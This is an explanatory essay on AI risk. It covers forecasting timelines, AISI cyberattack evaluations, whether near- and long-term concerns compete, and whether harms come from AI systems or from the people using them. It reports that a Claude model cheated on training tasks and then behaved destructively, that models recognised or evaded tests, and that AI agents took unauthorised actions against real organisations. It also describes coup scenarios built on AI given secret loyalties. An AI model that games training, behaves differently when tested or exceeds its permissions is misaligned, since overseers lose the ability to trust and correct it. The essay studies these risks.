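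| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | It is possible to automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |

Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the difference in milestones. An AI that outperforms a company's researchers may not be able to repair a roof, let alone do it more cheaply than a roofer. The survey answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published in September 2026, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. But differences between respondents can't explain the 56-year gap between the answers to the two survey questions. The researchers who ran the survey are not sure what caused it, though differences in definition and wording may have contributed.

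The AI Futures dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If governments or companies slowed it and the milestone arrived in 2032, the forecast would not have been wrong.

It seems better to record a risk with the capability it requires than to label it long-term. The condition "once AI can do a laboratory's research without people" meant the same thing in August as in November, though the AI Futures Project had changed its estimate of when that would happen. A risk register could give the latest estimate next to the condition, with the forecaster's name and the date of the forecast.

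### Does dangerous AI have to be general?

All of these milestones describe AI that can replace people across a wide range of work. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that many serious risks don't require such general AI. An expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need a model that is very capable in biology, but it could be useless at everything else. The same goes for large-scale cyberattacks. If AI continues to improve unevenly, the first society-wide harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in others.

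The argument seems right about what is necessary. It also gives someone who expects AGI in 2060, or never, reason to worry about biological weapons in the next few years. The article quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who suggests thinking about "timelines till things get crazy" instead of timelines to AGI.

In practice, though, dangerous skills in one field may arrive together with general ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Forecasts of general progress therefore still help predict when narrow dangers will arrive, even if they arrive well before AGI. It would also be hard for a company to avoid the dangerous skill by leaving it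 out of training.

Biology has better examples of narrow systems, such as models that work only with proteins. AISI tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models would make them safer. It did, but the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

Transformer makes an exception for loss of control, which it says does depend on AGI. That may be too strong, because a system that was good only at breaking into computers and copying itself might be very hard to recall.

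### From forecast to measurement: cyberattacks

A few years ago, complex cyberattacks carried out by AI alone were mostly a forecast. AISI's tests now track AI's ability to carry out such attacks from one generation of models to the next.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, summarises the first two years of results. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that requires up to ten years of experience. These were controlled tests of what models could do, so they don't show how criminals were using them.

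AISI also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by February the estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over a year, a task length of one hour would grow to almost three hours at the slower rate and almost six at the faster one.

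The new models Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, then exceeded even the faster trend. They almost always succeeded on the longest tasks in the set, which would take an expert 12 hours according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so AISI could no longer tell how long a task had to be before the models began to fail. AISI also cautions that task length predicts performance imperfectly, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

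Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks used to test whether a model can combine many steps into a whole attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, although AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts. By May it had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

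OpenAI designated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability in September 2026. This was the company's own classification, but AISI published strong evidence of the model's abilities on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

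According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range was therefore out of date as a test of the best models the first time AISI used it. The same can happen to a countermeasure that takes longer to build than the threat takes to arrive.

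The result has important limits because AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and a setup error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

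Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, found a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown security flaws, though success rates were much lower than in the other evaluation. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any at the highest level, "elite". The two evaluations suggest a large and real gain, but not that the model makes human experts unnecessary.

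Evidence of harm outside the laboratory is more limited. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which interrupted services or compromised systems. The attackers used known weaknesses and gained no abilities beyond those of ordinary criminals, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In November an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the investigation was still under way. AI agents have also taken unauthorised action against real organisations during tests, without a criminal directing them.

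Cyberattack risk has no single time horizon. AI-assisted attacks are already happening. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can reliably get past an alert security team in a well-protected organisation.

How long defenders have to prepare also depends on how quickly these abilities spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI notes that this does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability. But if they caught up with GPT-6 Astra after a similar delay, a hospital that needed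 a year to replace its oldest computers would not finish in time, even if it started now.

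## Do near-term and long-term concerns compete?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. Critics soon objected that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from harms that AI already causes. Others argue that focusing on present harms leaves society unprepared for much worse ones.

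Both complaints assume that the two concerns compete for the same limited resources. That could be true of committee time in a parliament but false of research grants, so the assumption needs separate evidence for public attention, research effort and political action.

### The distraction charge and its opposite

Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected several early objections in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted people to focus on privacy, bias and AI's environmental and social effects because these are actually happening. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" and suspected that the statement was really an attempt to slow or distort the EU AI Act. The linguist Emily Bender accused powerful latecomers of "ridiculous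 distraction tactics". The journal *Nature* also sided with the critics in a June 2023 editorial.

Riedl's objection is about scarcity, so it would hold even if everyone who signed the statement was sincere. Bryson's and Bender's depend on the signatories' motives, and a company with a selfish reason to warn of a danger may still be right about it.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a version of the charge without accusing anyone of bad faith. They argue that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is easy to picture, whereas harm that builds up through years of ordinary use has no single event to notice. They call the result "trajectory neglect". It also affects people who work on present harms if they look only for individual bad outputs or incidents.

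The opposite charge rests on the size of the possible loss. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to *Nature*'s editorial, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity can't wait for evidence of harm, because it would have no chance to learn from an existential catastrophe. They describe a "preparedness gap", citing a 2025 index in which none of seven AI companies scored above a D for existential safety planning.

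The Future of Life Institute, which produced the index, also campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral grader. Even fair grades wouldn't show that concern about bias or privacy caused the gap. Commercial rivalry seems a more likely cause.

### Can one society manage both?

Sætra and Danaher find the quarrel strange by the standards of ordinary risk management, where organisations routinely handle very different risks together. They imagine a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another worries about whether a carbon-intensive business has a future. A competent management team would prevent the spills and also start changing the business.

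Sætra and Danaher's reply relies on two principles: effort should be proportional to the level of risk, and responses to different risks should fit together. An organisation can take a risk seriously and still tolerate it for now. They want to avoid both overlooking a real existential risk and inventing one, then spending resources to prevent it. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* reaches a similar position from the critics' side. It warns against letting apocalyptic predictions distract from more immediate concerns, but also says society is big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time.

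Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that their approach won't satisfy everyone. Some critics think that choosing which risks to measure is itself political, and people who suspect the other side of a sinister agenda are unlikely to work with it to chart the likelihood and impact of risks.

The comparison with a company is also weak because a company's board can divide one budget between two problems, while nobody is in charge of dividing a society's attention. The two sides would also have to agree roughly on how likely extinction is, which is much of what they disagree about. For example, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines each step in the usual argument for extinction, from an explosive growth in machine intelligence to a superintelligence with lethal goals. Someone who rejects those steps would think money spent on preventing extinction is wasted, and someone who accepts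 them would think it is well spent, whether or not it would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Whether money moves from one to the other is a factual question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, although it allows that some distraction may occur. The argument is unsupported rather than disproved, because the evidence on public attention is much better than the evidence on anything else, including funding.

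### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments that they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

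Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact.

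If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, people who have just read headlines about extinction should rate those harms lower than people who saw no headlines. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
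| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, so luck is a reasonable explanation. But it wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate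 every type of outcome, while the second study asked for only one rating of each kind.

In the third study, all the groups, including the one that had read about extinction, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The groups rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because a catastrophe for all of humanity should have the larger impact by definition. Some participants may not have taken the scenario literally.

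The main limit of the experiments is that participants did not have to choose between risks. They could rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of coverage. They did not test lawmakers or funders, who have fixed hours and budgets and hear from lobbyists as well as reading the news.

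In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is about as much as the results can support. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That conclusion is too strong, because most of the critics were also worried about money and law.

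It is also unclear how much public attention the risk of extinction can hold. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, tested messages about AI and found that concern rises when they describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They think campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If they are right, those campaigns have probably not crowded out many other concerns, at least among the general public.

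### Research effort

Researchers who study extinction and researchers who study discrimination often belong to separate fields, usually called AI safety and AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how much the two fields deal with each other, using 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so its 1,780 papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

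A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores below 3 counted as low. Nineteen papers had no full text available, and the rest fell into four groups.

| Group | Engages with the other field? | Combines their ideas? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 95.4% |
| Coexistence, with separate agendas side by side | No | Yes | 72 papers |
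| Bridging, with open disagreement and shared work | Yes | Yes | 59 papers |
| Confrontation, which rejects the other field's approach | Yes | No | 32 papers |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but such papers were rare in both fields (1.48% in ethics and 0.34% in safety).

The two fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems. Both want to understand how AI systems reach their outputs, though their purposes may differ. An ethics researcher may want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher may want to monitor what a model is doing internally. Both doubt that popular tests measure what they are supposed to. Both also study misuse, weak governance, poor records of training data, and how to build human values into a system.

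Sometimes a safeguard for one concern makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. Here the competition is between properties of a model rather than between two research fields, and engineers would face it even with unlimited funding.

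Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tension between the fields, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on a new way to measure fairness in hiring counts as disengaged even if extinction was irrelevant to its topic. They also left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which may include many people who combine the two concerns. Including it could have lowered the figure.

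The counts also depend on uncertain coding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers: all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare groups, and 100 of the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of those changes may have corrected human mistakes, but the later figures no longer measure independent agreement. One person assigned the categories in the list of shared problems, with no independent check. It seems safe to conclude that most papers do not engage with the other field, but the count of 59 bridging papers is less reliable, and the true number might be, say, 40 or 90.

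Even a perfect count would not show competition, because two fields can ignore each other without taking anything from each other. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million a year to ethics research and $2 million to safety research, then raises the safety budget to $8 million. The fields are competing if the foundation pays for this by cutting ethics to $4 million, but not if it leaves ethics at $10 million. The researchers might write the same papers in either case, without mentioning each other.

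To find out whether concern about long-term risks takes resources from work on present harms, researchers would have to follow grants, jobs and students over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left funding out of their study. The few public facts do not suggest that support for work on present harms has collapsed. In November 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, ten large American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But nobody knows what they would have given without the publicity, so the announcement is evidence against only the strongest versions of the claim.

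### Political action

Most of the evidence on lawmaking comes from individual cases, and they support different answers. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk. The British organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to harms such as bias and disinformation. That division of labour is sensible only if those processes work, since otherwise those harms would be neglected.

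*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites California governor Gavin Newsom as an example of a politician who acted on present harms while judging proposals about future ones critically. In September 2024 he vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models and signed several others on issues such as deepfakes. The example shows that a politician can consider present and future harms separately, but not what else California's legislature might have passed in the time it spent on the vetoed bill.

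Bryson's suspicion about the EU AI Act is easier to check against events. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its high-risk list deals mainly with present harms. Any attempt to stop the law with talk of extinction failed, though such talk may still have weakened particular clauses.

Asking policymakers directly would help, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. But ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so a change in officials' opinions could be due to ChatGPT instead of warnings about extinction. A more convincing study would compare similar legislatures that heard different amounts about existential risk, and count the staff, hearings and money that each gave to present harms. Without evidence like that, we don't know whether warnings about extinction have displaced laws on present harms.

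### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The debate has treated present harms and existential risk as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that existential risk could grow out of present harms. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would be an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for some misguided goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes a collapse that society can't recover from.

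She illustrates the second path with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated content has made it hard to agree on basic facts, and criminals break into networks through household devices. Constant surveillance has worn away trust in government and discouraged dissent. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Society survives these problems until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments that nobody trusts can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

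The steps in this argument have very different amounts of support.

| Step | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to separate harms, such as fraud and cyberattacks | Documented cases | Reliable figures on how common many of them are |
| A failure in one system spreads to others | Known failures in power grids and financial markets | Many cases in which AI was the cause |
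| Repeated harms weaken society's ability to recover | Plausible mechanisms, some from research on social media | Measurements over time |
| A large shock hits several systems at once | AI has completed simulated attacks on industrial controls | Any real attack close to this size |
| People and institutions fail to change course | The scenario itself | A reason why opposition would fail everywhere |
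| The collapse is permanent | An argument from how connected the world now is | A historical case or a tested model |

The third step matters most for the link between present harms and catastrophe, and it is very hard to test. Li and colleagues explain why with the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reassuring answer may be acceptable, while the conversations as a whole make the person more suspicious. If the person also becomes lonelier, chatbot use may be a cause of the loneliness, a result of it, or both. An average across all users could hide severe harm to a small group. Li and colleagues present such mechanisms as hypotheses, and they note that repeated use can also help people.

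Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the fifth step. In his view, Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles. Voters, unions and courts have changed the course of earlier technologies, and they would probably react to mass unemployment long before 2040.

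This is mostly fair, although Kasirzadeh does mention resistance. In her account, citizens object to surveillance and governments respond with more of it. She also allows for partial recoveries, but she doesn't explain why resistance would never succeed for long. But Jedlička's alternative isn't necessarily comforting, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself set off serious social conflict.

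On the final step, Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread than that its effects are permanent. Grey and Segerie, who take existential risk very seriously, describe a collapse with no recovery as possible but extremely improbable. Kasirzadeh herself says that researchers still have to build and validate the models of feedback her hypothesis needs.

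The chance of the whole path depends heavily on these later steps. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone accepts the first three steps and gives each of the last three a one-in-five chance, given that everything before it has happened. The whole path then has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance. The path without its last step, which ends in a terrible but recoverable catastrophe, has a 4% chance. Kasirzadeh also offers this weaker version of her hypothesis, which is easier to defend.

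Even if only the weaker version is right, some work serves both concerns. Protecting a power company from criminals helps its customers now and removes one possible trigger for a wider collapse. But Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm could become existential, and it would be a mistake to value present harms only as early stages of something worse. When software wrongly denies a family a mortgage, the family deserves a remedy even if the error could never threaten civilisation.

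The accumulative hypothesis does not remove competition for resources either. Fairer lending software would do little to stop a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh recommends addressing the decisive path through central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, and the accumulative path through a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. A government with money for only one of these approaches would still have to choose between them.

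## Which risks come from the AI system itself, and which from the power it gives people?

An AI system can hurt people because it behaves in a way nobody wanted or because it does what a malicious user wants. These risks need different precautions. Better testing might stop a chatbot from inventing a drug dose, but it would not stop a poisoner from using the chatbot, and accurate doses would make the chatbot more useful to them.

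### A test with two questions

To tell the sources apart, it helps to ask whether a harm would remain if every user meant well, and whether it would remain if the system did exactly what it was told. A harm that would remain in the first case but not the second comes from the system. If the reverse is true, the harm comes from the power that AI gives people.

| Risk | Does it remain if every user means well? | Does it remain if the system does exactly what it is told? | Source |
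|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | Yes | No | The system (unreliable output) |
| A system hides its actions from its developers in pursuit of its own goal | Yes | No | The system (misalignment) |
| A terrorist gets an AI system's help with a weapon | No | Yes | People's power (weapons misuse) |
| A general uses AI systems to take over a country | No | Yes | People's power (seizure of power) |

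In this test, "told" has to refer to what people meant, because a system can follow its literal instructions and still be misaligned. The triage tool that learned to put quick, minor cases first did what its engineers asked for but not what they wanted. Users "mean well" if they aren't trying to hurt anyone or to take power they have no right to. Their own opinion can't decide this, since a general who cancels elections may sincerely believe he is saving the country.

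Some harms come from many copies of an AI system acting at once, rather than from a fault in the system or from someone misusing it. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* gives the example of a bot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person enjoys a walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park becomes terribly crowded, even though everyone meant well and every copy worked as intended.

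Both answers can also be no. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into breaking its developer's rules, the harm would not have happened if either the user had been honest or the chatbot had followed the rules. The test then identifies two places to intervene, which is more useful to a safety team than a single label.

### Harm from the system's own behaviour

Most unreliable output comes from ordinary errors that can be explained without reference to the model's goals, such as misreading a question or filling a gap with something plausible. Misalignment is harder to recognise, and much of the evidence for it comes from experiments by AI companies.

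Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes several cases of AI systems misbehaving in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. In one, researchers told a Claude model not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that it had concluded it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by instead inviting the model to cheat, telling it that this would help them understand the training tasks better.

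No malicious user took part, so the behaviour came from the system. But the wording of an instruction greatly changed how the model behaved elsewhere, which the researchers had not expected. That makes it hard to be confident that any system will do exactly what it is told.

Some critics dismiss such experiments as entrapment, because researchers set up a situation that invites bad behaviour and then report that behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that this experiment used real tasks from Anthropic's own production training. He also doubts that tests before release would catch every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered the internals of another model so that it no longer recognised tests, it behaved worse.

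People disagree much more about whether misalignment will lead to disaster. According to an old argument, a sufficiently capable system will try to gain power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei finds this too theoretical. In his experience, models absorb many humanlike motives from their training text and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. He still considers misalignment a real risk, because he expects some of the strange behaviours that training produces to be persistent and destructive.

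Some readers of the essay replied that the argument never depended on a model's personality. If power helps with ambitious goals, developers who want the most effective systems may end up with ones that seek power. Amodei's evidence comes from today's models, while his critics are mostly talking about much more capable ones, so the experiments can't yet show who is right.

### Wide access, and a sum about rare people

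Wide access to AI gives many individuals and small groups abilities that used to require rare expertise. If access is instead concentrated in a few people, such as the heads of a government, an army or an AI company, they gain abilities that nobody else can match.

Amodei worries that wide access to AI would bring together ability and motive, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers at random rarely has the patience to acquire the skill. There have been exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the scarcity of expertise has helped protect the public, and it would stop doing so if AI could guide an untrained person through the work.

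The more people are able to cause mass harm, the more likely it is that at least one of them would do it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would cause mass harm if they could. The expected number of such people is 0.01 among 10,000 people with the ability and 10 among 10 million. If each person's intentions are independent of everyone else's, the chance that the group contains at least one is about 1% in the first case and over 99.9% in the second.

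This calculation leaves out a lot. For example, it uses the same rate for experts and novices, but Amodei thinks experts are less likely to have the motive. If the experts' rate were one in ten million, the first figure would fall to 0.001, and wider access would multiply the danger by 10,000 instead of 1,000.

It also counts people who would cause harm, not attacks that succeed. Amodei considers this gap the best objection to his view. Months of laboratory work may be too much for most disturbed people, even with patient guidance, and a disease might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at a chosen enemy. The police may catch some of those who try. Companies that make DNA to order could turn others away, though in January 2026 no US federal rule required them to check their orders. If each of the ten dangerous people had a one-in-a-hundred chance of carrying out an attack, the expected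 number of attacks would be 0.1.

Other omissions make the calculation too reassuring. A group can recruit one person who has the motive and another who has the skill, and AI may help existing experts do worse things. The calculation also doesn't specify a time period or estimate how many people an attack would kill. It is a good reason to care how many people have a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

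### What a trial with laboratory novices found

How far AI has widened access is partly an empirical question, and the best direct evidence is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave one group AI models and the other only the internet, and asked both to attempt tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Comparing the groups measures marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond what the internet already makes possible.

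The primary result showed no significant difference between the groups. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. Following written advice is apparently far from enough to make an experiment work.

But a trial with so few completions could easily miss a real effect. If ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not clearly better on any of them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62 times, includes a slight hindrance, no effect and a doubling.

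Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested a larger effect, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't refute a doubling. Their result deserves more weight for the models they used, because they tested people at a laboratory bench and Anthropic had a commercial and political interest in the question.

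However, those models are now well over a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. This trial doesn't show that current models are safe in a novice's hands, and models' better scores on written biology tests don't show that they have made novices competent.

### Concentrated power and the argument about coups

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

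They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every security check, go into use in the army or the civil service, and later act for the person who built them. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use those systems' superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

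An AI system with a secret loyalty is hard to classify with the two-question test. It secretly obeys one person and works against everyone else who gives it orders. If it helped carry out a coup, its behavior would look like misalignment to the government that bought it, but the coup would be misuse by the person who planted the loyalty. An investigation that looked only for faulty training might miss the culprit.

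Amodei has a similar fear. Autocrats have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and some balk at cruel ones, but an AI system might not. He worries most about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, mass propaganda and AI advice on strategy. In democracies, he would completely ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses in defence, so he asks for close oversight of them to prevent a handful of people from commanding an army of drones on their own. He also wants the public to watch AI companies closely, including his own.

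One weakness of the argument is that it requires armies and governments to hand over so much work to AI that the remaining people could no longer resist a coup. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which was not a response to the paper on coups, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will take decades to absorb AI. If they are right, legislators will have time to regulate military AI before any general could rely on it.

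A coup plotter would also have to trust the AI. If nobody knows how to make a powerful system reliably loyal, a coup that depends on one may fail, or turn into a loss of control in which the plotter loses power along with everyone else. People who think misalignment is likely and hard to solve therefore tend to worry less about coups.

Rivals with their own AI might also stop the plotter. Amodei accepts this only if their systems are about as capable as the plotter's, and he fears that a small lead could grow once each generation of AI helps build the next. He adds that a balance of power between countries would not protect their citizens, because each government could still use AI against its own people.

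There has never been a coup of this kind, so any probability is a guess. There is much better evidence that coups need many helpers, since many have failed when soldiers refused to fire. Some of the paper's recommendations make sense even if the probability is quite low. For example, governments could buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, and outside auditors could check models for hidden loyalties.

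### Remedies that work against each other

Suppose a government that fears biological weapons allows only three vetted companies to run the most capable models, and makes them monitor everything their customers ask. Far fewer people could then use AI to make such a weapon. But the leaders of the three companies, and the officials who supervise them, would have abilities that nobody else had and a record of what millions of people were asking. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

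If a company publishes its model for anyone to download, no president or executive has a monopoly on it, but nobody can recall it or keep its safeguards in place. Anthropic guards against biological misuse with a filter that detects and blocks dangerous answers. The filter adds close to 5% to the running costs of some models, and Amodei worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. Someone running a downloaded model could leave the filter out.

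A middle course between monopoly and open access would be to give access to vetted users at many institutions. If a thousand hospitals, universities, courts and public agencies each had ten such users, 10,000 people would have access. If one person in a million were dangerous, the expected number of dangerous users would be 0.01, as in the earlier calculation, and no single leader would have a monopoly. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest systems among several parties, which could be done this way without making them available to everyone. Whoever chose the institutions would still have considerable power, so that choice would need its own oversight.

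Some measures avoid the conflict. Auditing a model for secret loyalties restrains its makers without teaching anyone to build a weapon. Faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air would reduce the damage from an attack, whoever carried it out. Amodei supports such defences but expects only limited help from them, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccination and treatment. He is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep pace if they invested enough.

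### Six types by accountability, five by threat

Other writers draw the line between systems and people differently. Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types of risk, and all but the first depend on what the AI's creators expected and wanted.

| Type | What distinguishes it | Example |
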